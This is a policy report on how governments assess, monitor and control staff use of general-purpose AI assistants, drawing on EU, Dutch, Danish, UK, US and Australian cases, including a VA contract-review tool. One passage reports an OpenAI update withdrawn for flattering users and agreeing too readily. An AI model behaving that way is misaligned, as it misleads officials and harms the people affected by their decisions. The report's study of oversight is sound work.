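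The audit covered AI in general, so it doesn't show how well any agency assessed a chat assistant. Its ten challenges aren't equally important, so "two out of ten" doesn't measure how well OMB protects privacy.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU will require some public bodies to assess effects on rights beyond privacy. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty, as do users of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment covers:

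- the process in which the body will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected in that context, and the specific harms they face
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The body must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. It can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must update its own if it considers that any of these elements has changed.

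Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant unless it counts as high-risk. If a council told its staff to use one to decide who gets benefits, the council would have to assess the effects on rights and take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

The duty to update an assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't help when an official uses an assistant in a new way without telling anyone. The public body has no assessment to update, because the assistant wasn't high-risk, and the body can't consider a change it doesn't know about. The EU has also delayed Article 27 until December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

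### What governments found when they assessed Copilot

The Dutch government tried to assess a general-purpose assistant's effects on rights before any law required it. SLM, the government's central unit for managing suppliers such as Microsoft, had already completed a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This version of Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and can draw on an organisation's own files.

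SLM's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government technology officers, reported that the data protection assessment found four high risks. Most came from Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processed personal data. For example, people could not fully exercise their right to see data about themselves, and organisations had too little control over the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service. SLM advised that public bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, but that small, supervised pilots could continue if they avoided high-risk uses and tasks aimed at processing personal data.

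SLM had less success with the rights assessment, which it began voluntarily to gain experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system. It planned to look for additional methods and seek guidance from the European Commission and the Dutch regulator.

The two attempts probably differed in the information they required. Microsoft's retention periods and access rights are much the same whether an official is summarising a report or drafting a letter. But the effect on a person's rights depends on what the official is doing, and SLM could not know that for the whole of government.

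#### Two revisions

The data protection assessment produced real changes. In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported that Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. The consultancy had reassessed the paid education version for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch schools of higher education and research institutes. It now found two medium risks and nine low ones:

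- Copilot could produce inaccurate or incomplete personal data in its replies (medium).
- Microsoft kept some data about the use of the service for 18 months, with names replaced by codes (medium).
- The other nine risks were low, but only if institutions took the recommended precautions, such as blocking access to Microsoft's search engine and monitoring the quality of the work.

*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that the same two medium risks remained after a further reassessment in May 2026. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and the article presents the result as support for using Copilot in government.

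Negotiation with the supplier therefore reduced the risks from the product's data handling. The accuracy risk has been harder to remove and, unlike the retention period, depends on the task. A wrong date could cost someone money if it appears in a benefit file, but matters little in a newsletter. Microsoft says Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them, so they should review what it writes.

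Microsoft has also added a filter meant to stop Copilot from evaluating employees based on workplace messages. This is a rare case of a supplier restricting a whole class of unplanned uses for every customer. But filtering can make replies about people incomplete. Privacy Company kept its rating at medium partly because institutions could not adjust the filters or switch them off.

The reassessments left the choice of tasks to the users' employers. Privacy Company wrote that institutions have a "serious responsibility" to determine which work and learning tasks they can permit. Each university or college must therefore make the decision that SLM had been unable to make for everyone.

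#### Denmark's closed list

Denmark's finance management agency and its central IT agency took a different approach. Their assessment of Copilot, Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), runs to 245 pages and covers only three uses:

1. General internal work, such as summarising a report or drafting a speech.
2. A support chat for staff questions about matters such as holiday rules and accounts.
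3. Casework about citizens, including drafts of letters and formal decisions.

The agencies state that nobody can rely on the assessment for anything else. They exclude fully automated decisions, profiling, any use by citizens themselves, and sensitive fields such as criminal cases, asylum and vulnerable children. An authority that wants to use Copilot for any of these must first add its own legal and risk assessment.

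The agencies assess each use separately, so they can give the same product different ratings. One of the 11 risks they list is that nobody in an authority takes responsibility for Copilot. Before any precautions, they rate this risk medium for internal work and high for the support chat and casework. If the authority appoints people to take responsibility for the risks, set rules and check samples of the logs, the ratings fall to low and medium respectively.

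Another risk on their list is "scope creep", where staff start using Copilot for purposes the authority hasn't approved. Asking Copilot which benefit claimants seem dishonest, for example, would come close to profiling, so the assessment would not cover it. A closed list of approved uses has a clear advantage here over a general description such as "drafting and summarising", which an official might think covers almost anything.

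A list doesn't stop anyone from typing the question, though. The agencies rely heavily on training, rules and checks within each authority, as their data protection officer pointed out. They also left out purely hypothetical scenarios and considered risks arising from the specific circumstances of the planned uses. This keeps a long document manageable, but it also leaves out unexpected uses, which are hypothetical until somebody tries them.

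The agencies rated the overall risk low to medium with the recommended measures in place. Each authority must still add details of its own work, including what personal data it handles and on what legal basis. This is a lot of work for a small authority, but it can start from a shared analysis of Microsoft's contracts and data flows instead of writing its own.

British bodies have divided the work in a similar way. NHS England offers a template for health organisations that use Copilot. It advises them to review different uses because the risk varies, and they may decide to write separate assessments for specific uses. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, drafted an assessment for its own staff's use of Copilot. Its template required a named owner for any remaining risk, with sign-off from a service director (ICO, 2024).

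### A language model chooses contracts to cancel

A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how quickly a general-purpose model can be given a consequential task. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia joined the review on 17 March. He was a software engineer with no experience in healthcare or government, and he worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, which Elon Musk then ran.

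The next day, Lavingia wrote the first version of a tool to pick out contracts that VA could cancel, according to ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation that obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool flagged. The tool ran on older OpenAI models already available through VA. Lavingia had to write a script to feed in the contracts, but nobody had to train a model for the job. A general-purpose model judged each contract by following written instructions.

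#### The instructions

The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, which often contained little more than a summary. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In a second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel.

The main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care. Lavingia also told the model to flag diversity programmes, "soft services" and work that VA's own staff could easily take over, and to consider whether prices were reasonable. The prompt didn't define diversity programmes or a reasonable price, and it didn't include information about how VA works or which contracts the law requires.

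Lavingia and colleagues revised the prompt after seeing earlier results. ProPublica analyzed the wording and found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

#### The errors

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica and the experts it consulted found several kinds of mistake:

- The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Correct values were available in public databases.
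- It flagged internet services for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from patient care. The standing instructions, which ProPublica reproduced, told it to spare healthcare IT that directly supported patient care.
- For one contract, it failed to find any of the details it was looking for and flagged the contract anyway. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.
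- It flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work, at a time when VA had a hiring freeze and planned large staff cuts.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had since cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. VA was reviewing all of its contracts, so it might have cancelled some of these without the model. It reported cancelling nearly 600 overall but did not give Congress the details that Democratic members wanted.

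#### The officials' response

Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and suitable tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. Lavingia added that VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

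Staff gave ProPublica a less reassuring account of the reviews, and many said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica doesn't establish that the same limits applied to contracts the model flagged. It reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and raised concerns about how the AI tool was governed.

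#### Did anyone assess the tool?

ProPublica doesn't mention an impact assessment, and VA's defence cited staff reviews, not any earlier assessment of the model. Someone may still have written one, but Lavingia had a working version on the second day of the job and spent the rest of the first week running contracts through it, which left very little time for an independent review.

It isn't clear that the rules required an assessment either. OMB issued M-25-21 about two weeks after Lavingia wrote the tool, so the earlier memorandum, M-24-10, still applied. Both memoranda were aimed mainly at direct effects on people's rights and safety, and cancelling a maintenance contract affects patients only indirectly. VA could also have argued that the list was not a principal basis for its decisions, because staff reviewed it.

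Even a short assessment could have exposed some of the flaws. Anyone asked whether the data suited the purpose would have had to consider the 10,000-character limit, and an independent reviewer could have compared a few contract values with the public database. Nobody needed to foresee every possible use of VA's OpenAI models to make those checks, because the use was known by the time Lavingia wrote the prompt, and the people running the tool had fully described it in their instructions.

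## Can monitoring and appeals catch what earlier checks miss?

Monitoring and appeals might transfer better to general-purpose models than earlier safeguards do, because they don't require anyone to predict how staff will use an assistant. The council couldn't test or assess the fraud question until someone thought of it, but a log can record the question as soon as the official types it, and a claimant can appeal against a wrong decision whatever led to it.

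The US rules lose part of this advantage because OMB's memo M-25-21 requires monitoring only for high-impact AI. An agency that has classed its assistant as not high-impact has no duty under the memo to check whether staff are putting it to high-impact uses. The chief AI officer can reclassify a use at any time, but only after learning about it.

### What monitoring needs

To monitor an open-ended assistant, an agency has to keep the prompts and answers, sort them by task, measure how often the answers to each task are wrong, and assign someone to act on the results.

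Keeping records is the easy part of monitoring, and it works just as well for general-purpose models as for single-purpose systems, because the software stores prompts the same way whether the user asks about fraud or requests a summary. OMB asks agencies to make their monitoring traceable where possible, though it doesn't specifically tell them to keep prompts.

Sorting is harder because the riskiest uses may be rare. Suppose the council's staff send 10,000 requests a month and 20 of them ask whom to investigate. A manager who reads 200 requests at random has a 67% chance of missing all 20 (0.998²⁰⁰). The manager would have to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If software grouped the requests by task first, the manager might find all 20 in a few minutes.

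The council would then need to know how many of the answers were wrong. It can check a summary the same day, but to check a list of suspects it must wait for investigators to finish, which may take months. Even then it learns only about the people it investigated, so it may never find out about a fraudulent claimant the assistant overlooked.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the harmful use. OMB tells agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly. That works for a fraud score, but an assistant that summarises well may still be bad at picking suspects. The council would want to stop only its use for picking suspects, and would have to rely on a rule for staff or an imperfect filter.

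#### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

The team behind GOV.UK Chat can report a single accuracy figure because the chatbot has one job. Experts mark each answer against published guidance, so a fall from 90% to 85% would mean that something had gone wrong. No single marking scheme covers everything a general-purpose assistant can be asked to do. The council could publish an up-to-date accuracy figure for the assistant's summaries, but that figure would not change if staff also asked the assistant to name suspects.

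User satisfaction can be measured for any task. In a trial at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 95% of users were very or somewhat satisfied with Microsoft 365 Copilot. But people can only be dissatisfied with errors they notice, so satisfaction ratings are least informative for the tasks that reviewers find hardest to check.

### What public servants use assistants for

Governments know how their staff use AI assistants mostly from what staff tell them. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) has some of the most detailed figures. The department gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff.

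Microsoft's dashboard showed the department how many people used Copilot each day and in which application. It counted around 72,000 actions, an average of 72 per user, but didn't show what they were for. To find out, the department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries, a 32% response rate, covering 1,424 uses.

| Task | Recorded uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
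| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 16.4% |
| Writing an email | 167 | 11.7% |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 153 | 10.7% |
| Asking simple questions | 124 | 8.7% |
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 8.0% |
| Ten other listed tasks | 547 | 38.4% |
| Anything else | 85 | 6.0% |

Most of this looks like routine office work, which supports the view that full safeguards for every use of an assistant would be wasteful. But the categories don't show the consequences of each use. "Summarising emails" could mean catching up after a holiday or condensing a citizen's complaint for the person who will decide it. Uses of Copilot that the department hadn't approved would also appear only if officials recorded them in a diary for their employer.

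The diaries give only a rough idea of how often Copilot made errors. When the department asked whether Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, 22% of respondents said yes, 43% said no and 11% didn't know. Almost all the rest gave no answer. The department couldn't tell which of the 43% had received no false information and which had missed it. Some interviewees admitted they might not check an answer thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

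The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a larger trial and reports a similar mix of tasks. The department gave licences to 3,549 people between October 2024 and March 2025, and 1,716 answered its survey. In 19 interviews, users most often mentioned meeting notes, searching for information and summarising documents. In the survey, 85% rated the accuracy of meeting notes as good or very good, but the department had no objective measure to compare this with.

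Frontline staff who deal directly with benefit claimants, such as those in Jobcentres, took no part in the trial. In April 2025, after the survey had closed, the department gave all staff the free version of Copilot. The published evidence therefore comes from head-office workers who used a different product from the one frontline staff received.

Other trials also relied on user reports. The Government Digital Service ran one with 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency distributed about 5,765 Copilot licences across 56 agencies and heard from more than 2,000 participants through surveys and consultations. Trials this large can estimate how common meeting summaries are, but they are less useful for finding a rare and risky use, because someone would have to notice it and be willing to report it.

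#### Tools the agency can't see

An agency's logs also miss everything that staff do with other companies' chatbots. Surveys suggest that this is common:

- In Canada, half of the public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools, according to KPMG (2025).
- About 27% of government professionals use AI tools that their organisation hasn't approved, Thomson Reuters found in its 2026 survey. The figure across all industries was 34%.
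- A New Zealand union surveyed 900 members, and 94% said they had started using AI on their own initiative, the NZ Herald reported. More than half (58%) said nobody had told them what they must not upload to public chatbots.

The percentages aren't comparable, because a public tool may be an approved one and a person can take the initiative with either.

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries and connects unapproved AI use to a lack of approved tools. In workplaces that provided few tools and little support, 64% of enthusiastic AI users had used personal logins, and 70% had used AI for work without their manager knowing. Google sponsored the research and sells such tools to governments, so it benefits from the conclusion that governments should provide more. The conclusion is still plausible, and it suggests that an agency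 could become unable to monitor some AI use if it makes its own assistant too restrictive.

Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023. About half of those users did so several times a week or more.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

AI companies have the same problem on a much larger scale, and have developed ways to study conversations without people reading them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. OpenAI has used a simpler method, in which models sort a sample of ChatGPT messages into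 fixed categories.

Grouping is better than a fixed list for detecting redirection because it can reveal a task that nobody thought to list. An agency could repeat the grouping every month and look for new groups. None of the government trials described above used such a method.

The minimum size protects privacy, but it also hides rare uses. If the system shows only tasks that at least 50 people have asked for, the council would learn that staff were using the assistant for fraud only after this had become common, and it would never see a single official's question. The council could instead have a model check every conversation against a list of sensitive purposes and flag individual cases. That would catch more but come closer to surveillance of staff.

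#### Objections from privacy and records law

Staff have reasons to object to monitoring. A log of prompts can show that an employee doesn't understand something, finds a particular colleague difficult or has asked about an illness. UK and EU data protection law lets employers monitor staff if they have a lawful basis, tell staff about it and keep it proportionate. At the Department for Business and Trade, even people without a Copilot licence worried about being monitored, and one interviewee asked, "Is it picking up anything I write?" Staff who expect their manager to read their prompts may move to a personal account, which the agency can't monitor.

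Logs also contain information about the public. If the official pastes in a claimant's file, the council has a second copy where few people would think to look. Privacy law favours deleting that copy soon, but an investigator or a claimant who is appealing may need it a year later.

Public-records law, however, may require an agency to keep or disclose the prompts that officials write for work. In 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Such disclosure is a form of oversight. But an agency that keeps every prompt may have to search and redact many of them, which gives it a reason to keep fewer.

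These objections are better arguments for limiting access and retention than for keeping no logs. An agency could let analysts see only grouped data and require a second person's approval to read an individual conversation. It could also copy the relevant exchange into the case file whenever AI contributed to a decision, and delete the rest sooner.

### No reports of AI at Veterans Affairs

An agency that doesn't read its logs may still hear about errors through incident reports. Clinicians at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals were using general-purpose assistants without the safeguards for high-impact AI. The hospitals already had a reporting system for medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

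It would be a mistake to conclude that AI had caused no incidents. Before a report can mention AI, someone has to notice the error, decide to report it, know that AI was involved and write that down. Suppose that AI-written notes contain 1,000 serious errors in a year. In this invented example, staff notice 10% of them and report 30% of those, which leaves 30 reports. The reporter knows that AI wrote the note in 20% of these cases and mentions it in a quarter of those:

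1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.5 reports

With an average of 1.5 reports a year, there is a 22% chance of finding none in a given year. The search found no reports, which shows only that the reporting system almost never records AI as a factor. The true number of errors at VA may be far lower than 1,000, but the search can't establish that.

VA's arrangements made each step less likely. Patients' records didn't label text from an AI assistant, so a colleague who found a wrong dose would see a note signed by a doctor. The reporting system's menu of causes didn't include AI, so a safety manager would probably file the report under what happened to the patient. VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the menu, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not formally decided. The centre's lead on AI told the inspectors that finding AI's role in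 an incident was "very tricky".

VA also couldn't have calculated an error rate from the reports, because it had no way to measure how much clinicians used the assistants.

After the inspectors' early warning in January 2026, the patient safety centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the system, look for AI when investigating the causes of serious incidents, and teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events. In the example above, a menu that got every informed reporter to mention AI would raise reports from 1.5 to six. The other 994 errors would still be missing, most because nobody noticed them.

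Labels would help more, because VA could then compare AI-written notes with others without waiting for reports. A purpose-built tool can add a label automatically. With a chat assistant, the clinician has to remember to add one after copying the text, and may forget. The Department for Business and Trade has a disclaimer for work that staff produce with AI, but neither users nor non-users mentioned it in interviews. Some users did add it while researchers watched them work.

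### When the supplier changes the model

An agency may also have to monitor for changes it didn't make, because a supplier can update an assistant without changing its name. The effects can be large. When Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between versions, partly because the later one was less likely to reason step by step when asked. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version was too flattering and agreed with users too readily. If an official already suspected a claimant, such a model would have been likely to agree, even without good evidence.

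New features can matter as much as new models. VA turned on web search in Copilot Chat after the inspectors' review, which may have fixed some errors and introduced others, such as advice from an unreliable website. A prompt that a clinician used the previous autumn may now produce a different note.

One product name can cover several models. Microsoft, for example, lets people choose between models in the consumer version of Copilot. If an agency's assistant offers the same choice, the log has to record which model produced each answer. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether a run of errors came from the task or the model.

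The names of government's own products can also be misleading. Two British departments used an assistant called Redbox, but the Department for Business and Trade's version had changed substantially by December 2025, when the government's AI incubator retired the original code. The department now calls its version DBT Assist (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). A test of one department's version would have been weak evidence about the other's.

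Version pinning, which means continuing to use one fixed version of a model, prevents unexpected changes until the supplier withdraws that version. It's most practical for agencies that build their own tools, since suppliers usually decide when to update finished products. A pinned model also keeps its known faults.

An agency that can't keep the model on one version can run a fixed set of test cases every week. This will reveal a large change even if the supplier hasn't announced one, but small changes are harder to detect. If an update doubled the error rate from 2% to 4%, a set of 100 cases would on average produce four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The set also contains only tasks the agency knows about, so the results of repeat tests don't apply to new uses any better than those of the first test did.

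### Contesting a decision without knowing about the AI

Appeals are about outcomes, which is a clear strength. If the council stops someone's benefits because of a false accusation of fraud, the claimant can produce bank statements and win, even if nobody involved knows that an AI assistant first suggested their name. For decisions that people could already challenge, this safeguard therefore applies to general-purpose language models without extra work.

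But a claimant who doesn't know about the AI can't contest its part in the decision. Neither they nor the person hearing the appeal has reason to ask what the official typed, whether the assistant misread a letter or why it singled out the claimant rather than a neighbour. If the assistant tends to single out people from one ethnic group, ten of them could win appeals and the council might still treat the cases as unrelated mistakes.

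Many effects of an assistant's output can't be appealed. An investigation is stressful even if it ends without a decision, and a patient whose notes contain an error has no decision to appeal. The patient could ask for a correction, but only if they read the notes and recognise the error.

Notice is supposed to solve this problem, but OMB no longer requires agencies to give it. Socitm, a British association for people who run public-sector technology, warns about decisions in which nobody can see the influence of generative AI. It cites a legal analysis of a current example, the Home Office's failure to tell asylum applicants that a model had summarised their evidence. If applicants knew this, they could at least ask to see the summary and compare it with what they had said.

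General notices about AI use are easy to give but don't help much. ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists what staff at the UK's data protection regulator use the assistant for, including drafting, summarising emails and analysing responses to public consultations. Someone who has complained to the regulator can learn from the list that staff might have used AI on their case. To find out whether they did, the person would need a record of that use, which exists only if the official made one or the agency can match its logs to its case files.

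### What the UK's public register records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template and public register for the algorithms that public bodies use. It is mandatory for central government departments and for other national bodies that deal with the public, but only recommended for councils and police forces. The OECD counted 125 records after departments met a target to publish one for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025.

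The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a body to publish a record if a tool interacts directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect them. Significant influence includes "meaningfully" assisting a decision, which is broader than the US test of whether AI was a principal basis for it. The requirement also depends on context, so software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application forms, but probably not if it digitises an archive.

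General-purpose assistants fall on both sides of that line. The policy's examples exclude ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot by individual civil servants to transcribe and summarise meetings. They include a tool that summarises submissions from the public if officials will read the summary before making a decision. One person could use Copilot for both tasks. The ICO's list of its own uses includes both kinds.

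A department has to decide whether to publish a record for the tool before it knows about most of these uses, so it faces the same difficulty as a US official classifying an assistant. The policy also allows only one record per tool. That suits a fraud-scoring tool, but if staff start using an existing assistant for something new, the department has no obvious way to report it except by revising the original record.

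The Department for Business and Trade's register entry, *Redbox*, describes what the software can do with documents, such as searching, summarising and extracting insights. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's entry, also titled *Redbox*, describes the assistant's scope as "wide and far reaching" and leaves staff to use it as they see fit. Both descriptions are honest, but neither names a decision that the assistant might affect. Someone who had written to either department could learn from the register that staff were able to summarise letters with Redbox, but not whether anyone had used it to summarise their letter.

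## What has been tried in place of approval by use case?

The register entries for Redbox describe the software because neither department could list every decision it might affect. Other agencies with this problem have based their controls on something easier to identify than a use, such as the staff, the prompt, the product or the company behind the model.

Most of the alternatives work alongside approval by use case, which few governments have given up entirely. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) says agencies must still keep a register of in-scope uses, with a named owner for each. According to APS Academy, they must also share the register with the DTA every six months.

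### Rules for staff

Written rules are the cheapest option. The agency lists which tools staff may use and for what purposes, and requires staff to take a course. Each employee then decides whether the rules allow a particular request.

Australian agencies describe some of these rules in the statements they must publish about their use of AI. The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages the government's debt, allows only approved tools within the Treasury's IT systems. It also forbids staff to enter sensitive, classified or market-sensitive information into public AI tools, according to ANU Cybernetics, a university group that tracks the statements. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI transparency statement* requires staff to complete training before using Copilot, and to confirm that they know the agency's AI policy before using generative AI tools online.

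In July 2026 the Department of Social Services added a stricter rule to its statement, banning any use of AI outside an approved use case, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a summary written by a language model. Every proposed use must first pass risk, legal, privacy and security checks. To follow the ban, staff need to know which uses are approved, but the department described its register of uses as only "substantially implemented".

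An IT team can enforce a rule about tools fairly easily by blocking a website, but a rule about purposes depends on the person typing the prompt. Under Socitm's template policy for its members, staff may use approved tools for drafting, summarising and automating repetitive tasks, and must treat any unlisted tool as unauthorised. Anyone who wants to use an unlisted tool must first explain its purpose, the data they will enter, the output they expect and how they will use it. The council in the earlier example would have wanted those answers before an official asked its assistant about fraud, but this part of the policy wouldn't have required them because the assistant was an approved tool.

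Socitm also tells organisations to define sensitive uses, such as allocating benefits or housing, and bars staff from relying on AI for critical decisions without human oversight. These rules might have helped, but the official could still have said that choosing whom to investigate wasn't a decision about benefits, or that reading the list counted as oversight.

There is little direct evidence that such rules change what people do. Surveys find many staff using unapproved chatbots, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when their AI advice contained errors, despite 20 hours of training. Outsiders can't easily check the rules either. *AI transparency in practice* assessed Australian agencies' statements and found them harder to locate than they should be.

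Even so, staff rules cover every tool and task from the first day, which no test can do.

### Approving a prompt and controlling changes

An agency can also write a prompt and approve it for use with one model version. It tests the two together on a fixed set of cases, records the results, and repeats the tests before changing either. The recorded error rate then applies to the combination that staff use.

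The DTA has tried this in procurement. IT suppliers apply to join its Digital Marketplace Panel 2 with case studies of their past work, and two staff members independently rate each one from 1 to 5. If their ratings differ by more than a point, they discuss it with a third person. The panel receives about 20,000 applications, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*.

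In the trial, a language model replaced one of the two raters. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes plans to put the models, prompts and data sets under change control and to document the method for each panel. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) sets out limits on how much the model's rating can affect the outcome. The model can't reject an application or judge value for money. If its rating differs significantly from the human's, or the case study is rated unacceptable, staff set the AI's rating aside and a second person reviews the application.

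The agency compared ratings on 268 past applications:

| | Two people | One person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings within one point of each other | 81% | 84% |
| Average difference between ratings | 0.92 | 0.76 |

With 268 applications, the gap in agreement could easily be due to chance. Agreement with human scores also doesn't show that the model's scores are accurate. Suppose people give a 3 to 40% of case studies, a 2 to 20%, a 4 to 20%, a 1 to 10% and a 5 to 10%. A program that gave every case study a 3 without reading it would be within one point of the human score 80% of the time and differ from it by 0.8 points on average, which is close to the model's results. The agency also measured correlation, which would reveal such a program, but iTnews doesn't report the figure.

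The DTA planned to repeat the comparison on 6,448 applications. Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, reviewed an earlier test on 100 submissions and found no high-risk issues, but it recommended a broader data set and more specialised statistics. The system has since gone into use, according to the DTA statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, which lists AI recommendations on applications among the agency's current uses of AI.

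If agreement stays at 84%, people will rate each case study about 1.16 times on average instead of twice, not counting the extra reviews of unacceptable ones. Because staff repeat this task thousands of times, the saving could justify a lot of testing. Few office tasks are repeated that often, and an official who needs help with one awkward letter won't wait for a test set. Testing each of the 135 prompts in the Veterans Affairs (VA) sharing app on 50 cases would mean marking 6,750 answers, and marking them again whenever the model changed.

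### Purpose-built tools in place of open chat

A purpose-built tool restricts use more than an approved prompt does, because the agency also controls the data and the interface. GOV.UK Chat and the VA's note-taking tool are examples.

When an AI tool has a fixed purpose, an agency can specify how staff should check its output. In September 2026, Australia's Department of Social Services disclosed a tool that turns scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into machine-readable text. The scheme compensates people who were sexually abused as children in institutions. APS AI Tracker reports that staff must compare the text with the original application before making any decision, and that the original remains authoritative. The department also promises that a person will check everything its general-purpose assistants produce, but it can't name one document to check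 against, because the relevant source depends on the request.

The main objection is that building a tool for each task takes a lot of work. The Government Digital Service spent 18 months running public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, which does one job. Even if the Department for Business and Trade had a purpose-built tool for each of the five most common tasks in its Copilot diaries, 44% of the recorded uses would not have one. Staff would still want a general-purpose assistant for those.

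Purpose-built tools therefore make most sense where mistakes are serious and the work is common enough to justify the cost, as with clinical notes.

### Assist, one assistant for a whole profession

The UK's Assist is a general-purpose assistant for one profession, the country's approximately 6,500 government communicators. A Cabinet Office team built it, piloted it from November 2023 and put it into full service in April 2025. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) calls it the first general-purpose AI tool approved for use across the UK government.

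Users can ask Assist for ideas, first drafts or comments on their work. According to the Cabinet Office, it draws on the profession's policies and standards as well as the model's general knowledge. The OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026) notes that it also has ready-made prompts for particular tasks. Users must complete training before they get access. Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025) tells them to check facts against official sources and to treat its output as a first draft. At the time, Assist could not open spreadsheets or look up current news.

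The central team still assesses individual uses, but it does so once for everybody. By May 2025 it had worked out precautions for more than 50 uses, and over 200 organisations had access to Assist. If 200 organisations had each assessed 50 uses, they would have done 10,000 assessments.

Most of the published results are about uptake:

- More than half of all government communicators had used Assist by May 2025. The same guide also gives an adoption rate of 70%, perhaps because it counts adoption in a different way.
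- About 30% of users logged in each week.
- 70% of government communicators had completed the training.

*Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* records that Assist passed the government's standard assessment for digital services in April 2025. This result does not measure how often Assist's drafts are wrong.

Government Communications' *STOP project* estimates that 45 staff from 17 departments saved 150 hours, or a little over three hours each, in one project on planning for crises. Because people often overestimate such savings, the team also compares how long tasks take with and without Assist. It warns that organisations have little guidance on how to train and support human reviewers to monitor AI effectively.

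Central evaluation works for Assist largely because its users do similar work. A communicator can type any question, including one about fraud, but is unlikely to have claimants' files to enter with it. A single assistant for every profession in government would lose this advantage and give the central team far more uses to assess. Sharing one tool also means that a bad update to Assist could affect 200 organisations at once.

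### Duties on the model's maker or seller

Governments can also put duties on the companies that make or sell models. In the United States they do this mainly through purchasing. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty.
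- Ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies how to apply the order. Neumann and colleagues explain that sellers must at least provide documents such as model cards, which summarise how a model was developed and tested. Depending on the planned use, agencies may also ask about training, evaluations, controls for business customers and changes made by other companies. System prompts appear under all of these headings except evaluations, and OMB doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether a disclosed prompt works.

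The truth-seeking principle could reduce risk even in unplanned uses, because a model that makes up fewer facts is safer for every task. Neutrality is harder to enforce because people disagree about what is neutral, and the one example the order names is itself a partisan issue. Neither principle covers whether an agency should use a model to choose whom to investigate.

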